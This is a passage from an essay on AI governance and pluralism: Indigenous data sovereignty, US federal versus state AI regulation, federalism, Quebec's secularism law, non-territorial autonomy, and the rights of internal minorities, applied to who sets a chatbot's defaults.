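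Outsiders can still send audio to Te Hiku's system and get a transcript back, without holding the archive. They must first sign a binding agreement not to use the system for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building their own collections of Māori text and speech, as Kukutai (2024) describes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. Te Hiku also accepts conditions on its use of other people's recordings. Under the terms for one set of archive material, listed in a 2024 media release carried by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Hiku may not profit from the recordings or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed, and a review must check whether its tools handle dialects better.

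A license binds only the people who sign it. In a post quoted in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023), the team asked where Whisper's makers got their Indigenous data and who gave them the right to build on it. New Zealand law gives the team little help. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and the law counts the Māori language as one. But Kukutai notes that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognize collective privacy.

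### UN bodies and Native nations since 2025

The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which advises the United Nations, called in 2025 for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in developing and governing AI. That year the UN human rights office also requested evidence for a study of Indigenous peoples' right to data, and the International Statistical Institute (2025) submitted *Indigenous Data Governance*. In a September 2026 opinion piece in the UN Chronicle, the United Nations' magazine, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University called for consent at every stage of an AI system's life. They also want Indigenous members with real votes on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and they say some knowledge should never be digitized.

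In the United States, some Native nations have begun to claim control over more than their data. Traci Morris, who heads the Tribal Nations Policy Institute at Arizona State University, uses the term "tribal digital sovereignty" to mean a nation's governance of its data, models, code, contracts and data centers. Her institute published a guidebook on it in November 2025. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports Morris's explanation and notes that the country's 575 federally recognized tribes may take as many different approaches. One value in the guidebook is "data as kin", the idea that a tribe owes its data the kind of care it owes relatives. A tribe that controlled its data but rented a company's model would have only part of the digital sovereignty Morris describes, because the company would still choose the model's defaults.

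The evidence on whether national AI strategies gave Indigenous peoples a say is thin. Miole and Park write that Indigenous peoples lack a say in AI policies, but they don't examine the strategies country by country. Brian Ritchie, a member of the Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded an AI company, told Axios that at many summits with Indigenous leaders he had seen no sign of Indigenous people being involved in training AI (*AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, 2026). His account is one person's experience and concerns companies more than governments. In New Zealand, the Māori advocate Dayle Takitimu was still calling in August 2026 for human rights and the Treaty to shape the country's AI (Tukaki, *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu*, 2026).

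The word "indigenous" in a strategy can also mislead. Indian officials call AI models "indigenous", as they do fighter jets, to mean that Indians made them. India's government has long held that all Indians are indigenous, so it doesn't apply the international term to the Adivasi, tribal peoples who number more than 100 million. Officials could therefore call a model indigenous even if no Adivasi community had consented to it.

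### Being included without being asked

Scraping a people's recordings can reduce erasure while violating consent. A company whose chatbot speaks poor Māori can fix this by collecting more Māori-language material from the web. The new version may pass every test of whether a group's values appear in a system's answers. But the sociologist Nick Couldry told Axios that taking data in this way is itself "a deeply colonial act", and improving the chatbot's Māori does not address that objection.

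Consent also affects whether knowledge missing from an AI model counts as a gap. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher, pointed out to Axios that Indigenous communities deliberately keep some knowledge private. If a chatbot can't describe a ceremony because the ceremony's guardians withheld the information, the omission doesn't erase the community. A developer can't tell a deliberate omission from an ordinary shortage of text without asking the community, and Sherbert thinks American companies are reluctant to take the time because they are racing Chinese ones.

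Refusal has drawbacks too. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that communities that lock knowledge away from researchers may also keep it from their own people, which stops it from being passed on. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, is willing to accept some delay. He told the New Zealand news site Scoop that harming a language can be worse than doing nothing, and that 50 percent accuracy is unacceptable for Māori. This is a reasonable position for an organization with a better tool of its own, but a people with 300 elderly speakers, no archive and no engineers might prefer a mediocre tool now to a good one after those speakers have died.

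Few peoples could fully copy Te Hiku, which had decades of recordings, government grants and thousands of volunteers. Speech recognition is also easier to build than a chatbot, and a people that wants a chatbot with its own defaults will probably have to adapt someone else's model, as most states do.

Indigenous peoples who control their data can still choose to use and share it. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, so tribes have good reason to want better data about themselves. Kukutai describes how tribes used a Māori-controlled platform during the Covid-19 pandemic to see vaccination rates by neighborhood and decide where to send their teams. Te Hiku shares in another way, by letting outsiders use the tool without giving them the archive.

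### Who speaks for a people

The Declaration lets each people choose its representatives, but a developer still has to know which people to ask. A Māori interviewee told the New Zealand news site The Spinoff that information about a family or tribe is collective, held by many people at once. A Māori speaker's family, clan and tribe may each have a claim to the same recording, so the speaker's signature alone may not be enough. Some research collections already carry digital labels that state a community's conditions for using its material, and one label indicates that several communities have rights in it. Kukutai describes the labels but doesn't explain who decides when those communities disagree.

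A body that speaks for everyone could also erase differences, as a national default does. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) reports that Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, is building synthetic voices for particular tribal dialects because other tools may offer only a generic, "pan-Māori" voice. Duncan and colleagues admit that their test favors the dialect of the far north. If a ministry made Te Hiku's model the standard for every Māori school, it would have the consent of five tribes but would be imposing their speech on the rest.

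Even those five tribes are hard to reach through a local office or school. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, 84 percent of their members live outside the Far North, so an override that applied only there would miss most of the people it was meant for.

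## Federalism and the limits of territory

Constitutions that divide power usually divide it by territory, which suits a group only if its members live close together. In a federation such as Canada, Germany or the United States, the constitution guarantees the regions certain powers that the national government can't take away by ordinary legislation. Regions therefore already have legal authority they could use to override a national default.

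### Exclusive and shared powers

Only one level of government may legislate under an exclusive power, while both may legislate under a shared one, and the constitution determines whose law prevails in a conflict, usually the nation's. In Canada, Parliament decides who may marry, and the provinces regulate wedding ceremonies and education. If the imagined country had Canada's constitution, its parliament could let the brother marry, but it couldn't tell a provincial school tutor how to discuss the wedding.

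Most federal constitutions are older than AI, so lawyers have to fit it under existing headings of government power. An AI tutor used in a school looks like a matter of education, but selling the same tutor in every province looks like trade. Two governments can therefore each have a plausible claim to regulate the same model.

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest suitable level of government should decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) takes two versions of it from political theorist Andreas Follesdal. In one version, the lowest level that can act effectively should have the power. In the other, communities should govern themselves on matters that mainly affect them, because self-government is valuable even when a higher level would be more efficient. Training a large model is too expensive for most regions, so the first version favors building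 it nationally. But changing a system prompt costs almost nothing, so a region could follow the second version and set its own defaults on the nation's model.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when national law displaces regional law on the same matter. In the United States, Congress can preempt state laws expressly. Courts can also find that it did so implicitly, because federal rules cover the whole field, nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the federal one.

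A national rule can set a minimum (a floor), a maximum (a ceiling) or both. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. Federal law on cigarette packs sets both, because it requires health warnings and stops states from requiring their own. Suppose a national law made public chatbots tell users when a legal rule had blocked an answer. A province could also make the chatbots name the rule, unless the national law set a ceiling too.

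A national floor works only if people agree on which rules are stronger. A $15 minimum wage is stronger than a $7.25 one, and naming a rule gives users more information than mentioning that one exists. Default answers about marriage can't be ranked this way. A warm answer about the wedding suits the brother, a traditional one suits his devout neighbors, and neither is simply more protective. National floors can therefore secure accuracy, disclosure or equal treatment, but they can't determine which of two opinions a region may prefer.

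### Washington and the states

American states have been regulating AI quickly. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted this year. The Trump administration has tried to slow the states down. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws count as "onerous".

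An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's year of objections on this ground. But pressure can still lead states to weaken or drop AI legislation. Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah Republican legislator's bill on advanced AI died after the White House objected to it. The legislator then unseated a sitting state senator.

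The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, went further. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state laws, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports. The FTC reasons that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies advertise their models as helpful, so shaping the answers without telling consumers is deceptive (Fentonmiller, 2026, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*). On this theory, a state law that requires such shaping conflicts with federal consumer law and gives way to it. The proposal's main example was the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

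Fentonmiller objects that the FTC identified no deceived consumers and ignored Supreme Court decisions on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The theory also fits poorly with how developers make chatbots, because all post-training steers a model, including post-training toward the federal government's idea of accuracy. And if the deception lies in hiding the steering, a developer that disclosed that its chatbot followed Colorado's rules would deceive nobody.

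At the end of November 2026 the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. It had several drafts to choose from:

- A House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.
- A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
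- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

On November 19, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", which would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that industry would prefer a single standard. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

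The FRONTIER Act's exemptions may matter more for national alignment than its prohibitions do. The Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so a state that bought an AI tutor for its schools could still choose the tutor's defaults.

The federal government already uses its own purchases this way. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The administration does not appear to have withdrawn the rules, though little is public about how strictly agencies enforce them.

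The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma that models must not favor, so many Americans would dispute that the order is neutral. But it allows a model to express an ideological judgment when the user's prompt asks for one, so each official can override the default to a small extent. The rules cover only what federal agencies buy. Colorado can buy a chatbot with different defaults, and the public can use whatever companies offer, although a company may not want to maintain a separate version for one customer.

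### Why regions should be able to differ

In *Dissenting by Deciding* (2005), the legal scholar Heather Gerken argues that people who are outvoted nationally but form a majority somewhere can govern there, rather than only protest, and show everyone else what their view looks like in practice. One of Gerken's examples is San Francisco, which issued marriage licenses to thousands of same-sex couples in 2004. California's courts later voided the marriages, but people across the country had already seen the weddings.

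A province that supported same-sex marriage could similarly give its schools a tutor that treated the brother's wedding as ordinary. Other provinces could then judge the results. Dissenters also become more disciplined when they govern, because provincial officials would have to write answers that churchgoing families could live with, which protesters never have to do.

The political theorist Jacob Levy emphasizes loyalty instead. In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), Levy argues that a constitution's limits on the national government need somebody strong enough to defend them. Provinces can do this when their residents feel attached to them, as many people in Quebec, Scotland and Catalonia do. On this view, a single national tutor carries a political risk even if every answer it gives is fair, because children who all learn history from the same source may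 grow up with less of the provincial loyalty that restrains the national government.

The economist Charles Tiebout gave a third reason in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). If towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, families can move to the one that suits them. Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. Few families meet these conditions, and hardly anyone would move to change how a chatbot answers questions about marriage. People can switch chatbots without moving, so Tiebout's reasoning is a stronger argument for letting individuals choose than for letting regions choose for them.

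### Madison's reply

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the United States Constitution, warned against small political units in *Federalist 10* (1787). A small society contains fewer interests, so one of them is more likely to form a majority, and its members can more easily act together against everyone else. In a large republic, a majority usually has to be a coalition of groups that disagree about other things.

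Suppose a country has ten churches, each with a tenth of the population and most of its members in its own province. No church is large enough to write the national tutor's answers on religion. If the provinces take over the tutor, each church can write the answers for its own province, and anyone living in another church's province can be given that church's answers, which couldn't happen under the national tutor.

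Madison's argument is much weaker if one group already dominates the whole country, because the permanent minority that Guinier worried about then loses every national vote, however large the republic is. The greater danger to minorities can therefore come from either the regions or the nation, depending on where each group lives.

### Where a group lives

Suppose a country has 10 million people. A group of 1 million all want one default for school tutors, and the other 9 million people want another. Each province may override the national default by majority vote, and one province has 1.2 million people. The table shows what happens as more of the group lives in that province.

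| Share of the group living in the province | Group's share of the province | People without the default they want |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (spread evenly across the country) | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 42% | 1,000,000 |
| 80% | 67% | 600,000 |
| 100% | 83% | 200,000 |

If four fifths of the group live in the province, they make up 800,000 of its 1.2 million people, or two thirds. They vote for an override and get the default they want, but the province's other 400,000 people lose the default they wanted. The override does nothing for the 200,000 members of the group who live elsewhere, where they make up about 2 percent of the population. It is still an improvement overall, because it reduces the number of people without their preferred default from 1 million to 600,000.

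If the group is spread evenly, it makes up a tenth of every province and wins in none of them. Regional override then gives it nothing, even though it has just as many members and they want the same things.

The result changes abruptly when 60 percent of the group live in the province. At 59 percent they are just short of a majority there and get nothing, while at 61 percent they control the default for everyone in the province. Whoever draws the boundaries can exploit this. If the national government split the province in half and joined each half to 600,000 outsiders, the group would go from two thirds of one province's population to a one-third minority in each of two provinces.

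### Quebec's secularism law

Quebec resembles the case in the table where most of the group lives in one province. French speakers make up about a fifth of Canadians but more than three quarters of Quebecers. In 2019 the province passed the *Act respecting the laicity of the State*, usually called Bill 21, which forbids certain public employees, including teachers and police officers, to wear religious symbols at work. The ban covers a Muslim teacher's headscarf and a Sikh police officer's turban.

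Defenders of the law say that a state can't be neutral about religion unless the people who exercise its authority look neutral. They add that Quebecers, who ended the Catholic Church's dominance of their schools and hospitals in the 1960s, may reasonably value secularism more than other Canadians do. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) thinks the law plainly targeted religious minorities.

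Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", lets Parliament or a provincial legislature pass a law that operates despite some Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression, equality, and legal rights such as protection from arbitrary detention. Each use expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, so voters get a chance to replace the government before any renewal. Quebec invoked the clause before any court had examined the law and has since renewed its use once.

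The legal challenge ended on November 27, 2026, with the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Six of the seven judges found that Quebec had used the clause validly. According to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026), Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature doesn't need an important objective, an earlier court ruling or any other justification to invoke the clause. The judges also refused, by four votes to three, to treat the Charter's guarantee of equality between men and women as a separate limit on the clause.

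The judges unanimously struck down one application of the law, its ban on face coverings in Quebec's legislature, which would have kept women who wear the niqab from serving as members. The notwithstanding clause can't override certain rights, including the right to stand for election.

It is less clear whether courts may formally declare that a law violates rights when the clause keeps it in force. The court's summary lists this power as one of the case's holdings, and lawyers told Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, that the power could lead to more challenges. But Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the question is settled. Three judges rejected the power and three would have used it against Quebec's law. Justice Sheilah Martin accepted it but saw no need for a declaration, because she would have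 struck the law down on other grounds. She has since left the court, which will hear a case from Saskatchewan on the same question in March 2027.

The clause's drafters expected elections to discourage its misuse. Rovinsky counters in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard* (2026) that elections can entrench a restriction on a minority when most voters support it. Legal scholar Leonid Sirota notes in *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (Double Aspect, 2026) that Quebecers re-elected the government that had passed Bill 21. This is close to what Madison feared, although Quebec, with about 9 million people, is not small. Gerken's argument also fits, since Quebecers used their provincial majority to enact a view of secularism that most of Canada rejects.

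Suppose a Canadian province passed a law requiring its school tutor to discourage pupils from wearing religious symbols. If the legislature invoked the notwithstanding clause, the courts couldn't strike the law down for violating freedom of religion. Because a province can override freedom of religion for five years at a time, that freedom isn't strictly part of a rights floor in Canada, unlike the right to stand for election, which the clause can't override.

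Minority rights law may also fail to cover the people whom a province outvotes. In the late 1980s Quebec banned English from outdoor commercial signs and shielded the ban with the notwithstanding clause. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), the Human Rights Committee decided that English-speaking Quebecers couldn't rely on Article 27, because a minority has to be a minority in the whole state. They won under the article on freedom of expression, and Quebec changed the law. By the same reasoning, the 400,000 people in the example would have no claim under Article 27, because the country's majority shares their views.

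### Autonomy without territory

Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, looked for a way for national groups to govern themselves when their members are scattered across a country. In the Austro-Hungarian Empire around 1900, Czechs and Germans often lived in the same towns, so any border between them would have left many people on the wrong side. Renner proposed in *State and Nation* (1899) that adults should declare a nationality much as they declared a religion. Each nationality would elect a body to run its schools and cultural institutions throughout the country, while the common state handled shared matters such as defense. Bauer developed the idea, now called non-territorial autonomy, in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907).

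This could help the evenly spread group. Its members could register and elect a council to choose the default for their children's tutor. A family would get the same tutor in the capital as in a mountain village, and its neighbors would keep theirs. If everyone in the group registered and agreed, everyone would have the default they wanted, but real groups contain dissenters, who need protections of their own.

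Estonia tried non-territorial autonomy between the world wars. A 1925 law let a minority with at least 3,000 members set up a cultural council with the power to run schools and tax its members. The German and Jewish minorities, both scattered and mostly urban, set up councils and ran their own schools. The Russian and Swedish minorities never set up councils because most of them lived in compact areas where they could control schools through ordinary local government.

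The councils worked for more than a decade, but the system had weaknesses. It depended on a register of members, which can be dangerous if a hostile government obtains it. The minimum size excluded the smallest groups. The councils also had no territory or police, so they could do little to resist the state. Provinces have more resources to resist an overbearing national government, though they wouldn't have stopped the Soviet army, whose takeover ended the councils in 1940. Estonia passed a new law on cultural autonomy in 1993, but limited membership to citizens at a time when about a third of the population, mostly Russian speakers, had no Estonian citizenship. Only two small groups, the Ingrian Finns and the Swedes, have set up councils under it.

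Non-territorial autonomy also works only for some subjects. Neighbors can use different school tutors, but they can't have different rules about a river that runs past both houses. Benefit claims need a common rule too, because neighbors in the same position should get the same treatment.

### A union of communities

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, think that a division between Washington and the states leaves out too many communities. AI systems now allocate welfare, process immigration claims and control access to housing. Mei and Broyde call these acts of rule, which need authority from the people subject to them. In their view, a patchwork of state laws passes for consent under American federalism, even though public bodies often adopt such systems without a vote, a debate or any way for people to refuse. They object similarly to European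 Union rules, which companies around the world follow because breaking them is expensive, not because anyone outside Europe agreed to them.

Their alternative draws on consociation, a union of communities that govern together while each keeps control of what matters most to it, such as education, language, religion and family life. The idea goes back to Johannes Althusius, a German jurist of the early seventeenth century. The political scientist Arend Lijphart revived it in the 1960s to explain politics in the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own schools, newspapers and broadcasters while their leaders shared power.

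Mei and Broyde would let tribal governments, tenant councils and other local institutions authorize or reject AI tools within their own domains. A tenant council could refuse a system that screens applicants for its building, even if the city and the state had approved it. Mei and Broyde would also treat the conditions attached to federal money as contracts, which local governments could decline. Individuals would have a right to refuse systems that present one group's moral assumptions as neutral, and would not have to prove harm first.

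The proposal keeps some of federalism by relying on American constitutional law to protect local authority against federal agencies. It also recognizes communities that have no province, so it could help the evenly spread group. It would also strengthen the objection to the December 2025 order, which used broadband money as leverage against state AI laws. But the right to refuse a funding condition helps a poor state less than a rich one, unless the state can refuse and still get the money.

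Giving many communities a say can also make it hard to decide anything together. Suppose a new national default needs the approval of five communities, and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, all five will accept about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). With ten communities, the chance falls to 11 percent. When they don't all accept, the old default stays in place, which benefits whoever wrote it. Mei and Broyde's version has less of this problem where a community decides only for itself, but a shared system such as a national benefits assistant can't have a different rule for every tenant council.

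Somebody also has to decide which communities count. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, written to end the war of the 1990s, shares power among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs and reserves the three seats of the presidency for them. So Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for the office. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination, but more than a decade later Bosnia had not changed the rule.

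## Minorities within minorities, and who belongs

Mei and Broyde propose letting tribal governments and tenant councils reject an AI system. These bodies would then be deciding for all their members, including any who wanted the system. Internal minorities are members of a minority community who dissent from it or are disadvantaged by its rules. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar (2000) calls their situation "the paradox of multicultural vulnerability". A state may give a community more power in order to treat it fairly, and the community may then use that power to deny some members rights that other citizens have.

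### One rule with two effects

The standard distinction between external protections and internal restrictions comes from the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). External protections limit what the larger society can do to a group, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit what the group's members can do, for example by punishing them for changing their religion. Kymlicka defends external protections that put groups on a more equal footing, and thinks liberals should object to internal restrictions on basic liberties. But he doubts that this objection entitles a state to impose liberal rules on a people it conquered.

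Some rules are hard to classify. Many Native American tribes hold land in common so that outsiders can't buy it plot by plot, as white buyers did after Congress began dividing reservations among individual owners in 1887. But common ownership also leaves members with no plot to sell or borrow against. Kymlicka treats this restriction as a by-product of protecting the land. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, replies that the restriction also holds the tribe together, because members who need money can't sell land and move away.

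Halley points out that Kymlicka is more critical of the Hutterites, a Christian group in Canada whose colonies also own everything jointly. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a colony after joining another church had no right to a share of its property. People who leave the tribe or the colony can end up equally poor, even though the two may have different reasons for common ownership.

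A more useful question is therefore how much protection a community would lose by loosening a restriction. A tribe, for example, could keep its land and pay members who leave. A religious school that blocks every chatbot except its own keeps out the national default, but also stops its pupils from finding other answers. If it lifted the block but kept its own assistant as the default, it would give up some protection while removing most of the restriction on its pupils.

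### Three court cases

Under a 1939 rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, a man who married an outsider could pass membership to his children, but a woman who married one could not. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man and raised their children in the Pueblo. The children spoke its language but couldn't vote in its elections, and they had no right to stay in the family home after her death.

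A 1968 act of Congress requires tribes to give people equal protection of their laws. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the United States Supreme Court held that the act didn't let Martinez enforce this requirement in federal court, and that the tribe's sovereignty shielded it from the suit. The Court didn't decide whether the rule was unfair and left the matter to the Pueblo, whose members voted in 2012 to change the rule.

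The case is usually read as one about sex discrimination, but Halley considers it from other positions too. For the children, who had grown up in the culture but didn't count as members, the rule put descent ahead of upbringing. For a young woman choosing a husband, it was an incentive to marry inside the tribe rather than outside it.

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out after eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed high school would draw them away from the faith. The state fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the fines violated the parents' freedom of religion. It said it was "highly speculative" that Amish children who later left the community would be unable to support themselves.

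Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered the parents' wishes and not the children's. Only one of the teenagers, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. Douglas wanted to hear from the others, who he thought might want to be pianists or astronauts.

In India, Shah Bano's husband divorced her after more than 40 years of marriage. She asked for monthly support under a criminal law that covers destitute wives of every religion. He argued that Muslim personal law required him to support her only for the waiting period after the divorce, usually about three months. In *Mohd. Ahmed Khan v. Shah Bano Begum* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld her award of about 179 rupees a month. The judges also gave their own reading of the Quran and called for a single civil code for all Indians.

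Many Muslims saw this as an attack on their religion, and under pressure from her community Shah Bano publicly rejected the judgment she had won. In 1986 Parliament passed a law that appeared to limit a Muslim husband's duty to support his former wife to the waiting period after divorce. The Supreme Court later softened the law's effect, ruling in 2001 that the husband must, within that period, provide for her future, and confirming in 2024 that divorced Muslim women could still use the general law. Shachar cites the 1985 case as an example of how a minority under pressure can feel obliged to unite around its traditions instead of reforming them.

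### How far the state should step in

Liberals generally agree that minorities may preserve their cultures, as Parekh observes in *Varied Moral World*, but they disagree about what a community owes its members in return.

In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) argues that group rights often strengthen men's control over women. Communities most want authority over marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, and their rules on these subjects usually affect women more than men. Kymlicka's test would catch a group that denied women the vote, but Okin thinks it misses most of what happens at home. In Israel's ultra-Orthodox schools, boys study religion and almost no secular subjects. Girls get a broader education, but it prepares them to support their husbands' religious study and raise many children. Okin sees no liberal justification for publicly funding such schools.

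Okin wrote that women in some patriarchal minorities might be better off if their cultures died out or, preferably, changed. Shachar objects that this treats women who stay as helpless victims and makes them choose between their rights and their culture. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denies wanting to eliminate any culture and says she is arguing against special rights meant to preserve cultures. She also wants separate discussions with a community's women, especially the young ones. Older women may find it hard to question rules that have shaped their whole lives, and may owe their standing to having followed them.

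Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, accepts much of this diagnosis but rejects state intervention as the remedy. In this view, the state should neither subsidize cultures nor reform them. A community's authority is legitimate as long as its members go along with it and are free to leave. If a bride says her family forced her to marry, a court should annul the marriage, but the state shouldn't try to reform the family.

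Okin objects that powerful members of a group may dominate the rest, that women who have learned since birth to feel inferior may accept almost anything, and that a family can stop a daughter from ever reaching a court. Kukathas concedes that all of this happens, but replies that elites run the state too and may use any new powers for themselves. Until the 1970s, Australian officials who mostly meant well took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their parents and had white families raise them. Kukathas adds that a state also denies women a voice when it dismisses their stated preferences as conditioning.

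These are good reasons to keep officials from breaking up families, but much weaker reasons to withhold information from a girl who asks for it. Shachar adds that those who most need to leave often lack the money, language skills, contacts and confidence to do so. Most members were also born into the community, so nobody can assume they chose its rules.

Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars present this as a choice between protecting groups and protecting women because they overlook how the state helps make women vulnerable. Canada's treatment of Sandra Lovelace supports that argument, since Parliament had written the rule that stripped her of her Indian status.

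The British philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that a law with a good purpose should usually bind everyone, and that if a group can safely ignore a law, it is probably unnecessary. If the pupils who rest on Saturdays could move the ministry's practice test to Sunday without causing problems, Barry's reasoning suggests letting every pupil move it. Critics reply that rules that apply to everyone tend to start from the majority's habits, which is why the ministry would never have scheduled the test for Christmas. Barry answered that a rule isn't unfair just because it burdens some people more than others.

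Barry would still let adults form groups with illiberal rules, as long as members could leave without losing too much. The state can't make old friends keep visiting a woman who has given up their faith, but it can stop the community from destroying her livelihood.

Shachar would divide authority over a subject between the state and the community so that neither controls all of it, an arrangement called joint governance. In a divorce, the community could decide whether it still considers the couple married, while the state decided on property, support and custody. Under Orthodox Jewish law, for example, a woman needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, and some husbands demand money for it. If state law gave each spouse half of the couple's savings after a year's separation, whether or not the husband consented, he couldn't get a larger share by withholding consent.

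A husband may also refuse a divorce out of spite. If the community could not make him consent within a set time, his wife could ask the state to end the marriage under civil law. Shachar expects the risk of losing authority this way to push religious leaders toward reform.

An Israeli case shows how such a division can work. A Muslim woman sought support from her daughter's alleged father, but a sharia court held that he wasn't the legal father because the parents had never married. Israel's Supreme Court left that ruling in place for religious purposes, but let a civil court order him to pay if the mother could prove he was the biological father.

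*Transforming Transformative Accommodation* tests the theory on lawsuits in which Palestinian Muslim wives in Israel sought support from their husbands, in both sharia and civil courts. It finds that the state and the community influence each other, so we can't assume that only the community will change. Joint governance also requires a state that the community can trust with a share of the authority. Tibetans, for example, would have good reason to reject an arrangement that let Chinese officials write half of every answer about their religion.

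### A teenager's questions

Suppose a 16-year-old girl in a strict religious community uses an AI assistant that its leaders have configured for their school. She asks what would happen if she left the community, how contraception works, and whether humans evolved from other animals. The scenario is plausible, since many ultra-Orthodox Jews already use "kosher" phones that block most of the internet. None of these works discusses chatbots, so the table is extrapolated from the theorists' general arguments.

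| Position | Leaving | Contraception | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okin | Practical help in confidence, even if the leaders object | Full medical information, the same for girls and boys | The scientific account |
| Kukathas | The leaders decide, but nobody may stop her from leaving | The leaders decide | The leaders decide |
| Barry | What any other pupil in the country would learn | The same medical facts as in any other school | The same biology as in any other school |
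| Shachar | The community explains what membership means to it, and the state explains her legal rights | The community explains its moral teaching, and the state supplies the medical facts | The community explains its account of creation, and the state supplies the science |

Joint governance suits the questions about contraception and evolution, because they divide fairly easily. The assistant could tell her that her community considers contraception wrong, then explain which methods work and where a girl of her age can get them. A reply that only told her to ask her mother could harm her, because emergency contraception works only within about five days of sex. On evolution, the assistant could describe the community's belief accurately and explain why biologists conclude that humans evolved. The question about leaving is harder to divide. If the community's part of the answer included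 the claim that everyone outside is miserable and immoral, a list of her legal rights might not reassure her much.

How much the assistant should say about leaving depends on what a right to leave includes. Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* compares three views of that right. Kukathas requires only a formal legal right. Joseph Raz also requires that members know what the larger society offers and have the general skills to succeed in it. Okin also wants the state to act against sexist practices that keep women from leaving.

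A formal right to leave is not enough for this girl. Suppose that 30 of the community's 100 teenagers would leave at 18 if they knew how, but only six find out. An observer might conclude that the 94 who stay all accept the community's rules, though 24 of them stayed only because nobody told them how to leave. Kukathas treats members' acquiescence as evidence that a community has at least minimal legitimacy, so even his view gives a reason to make sure members know they have a choice.

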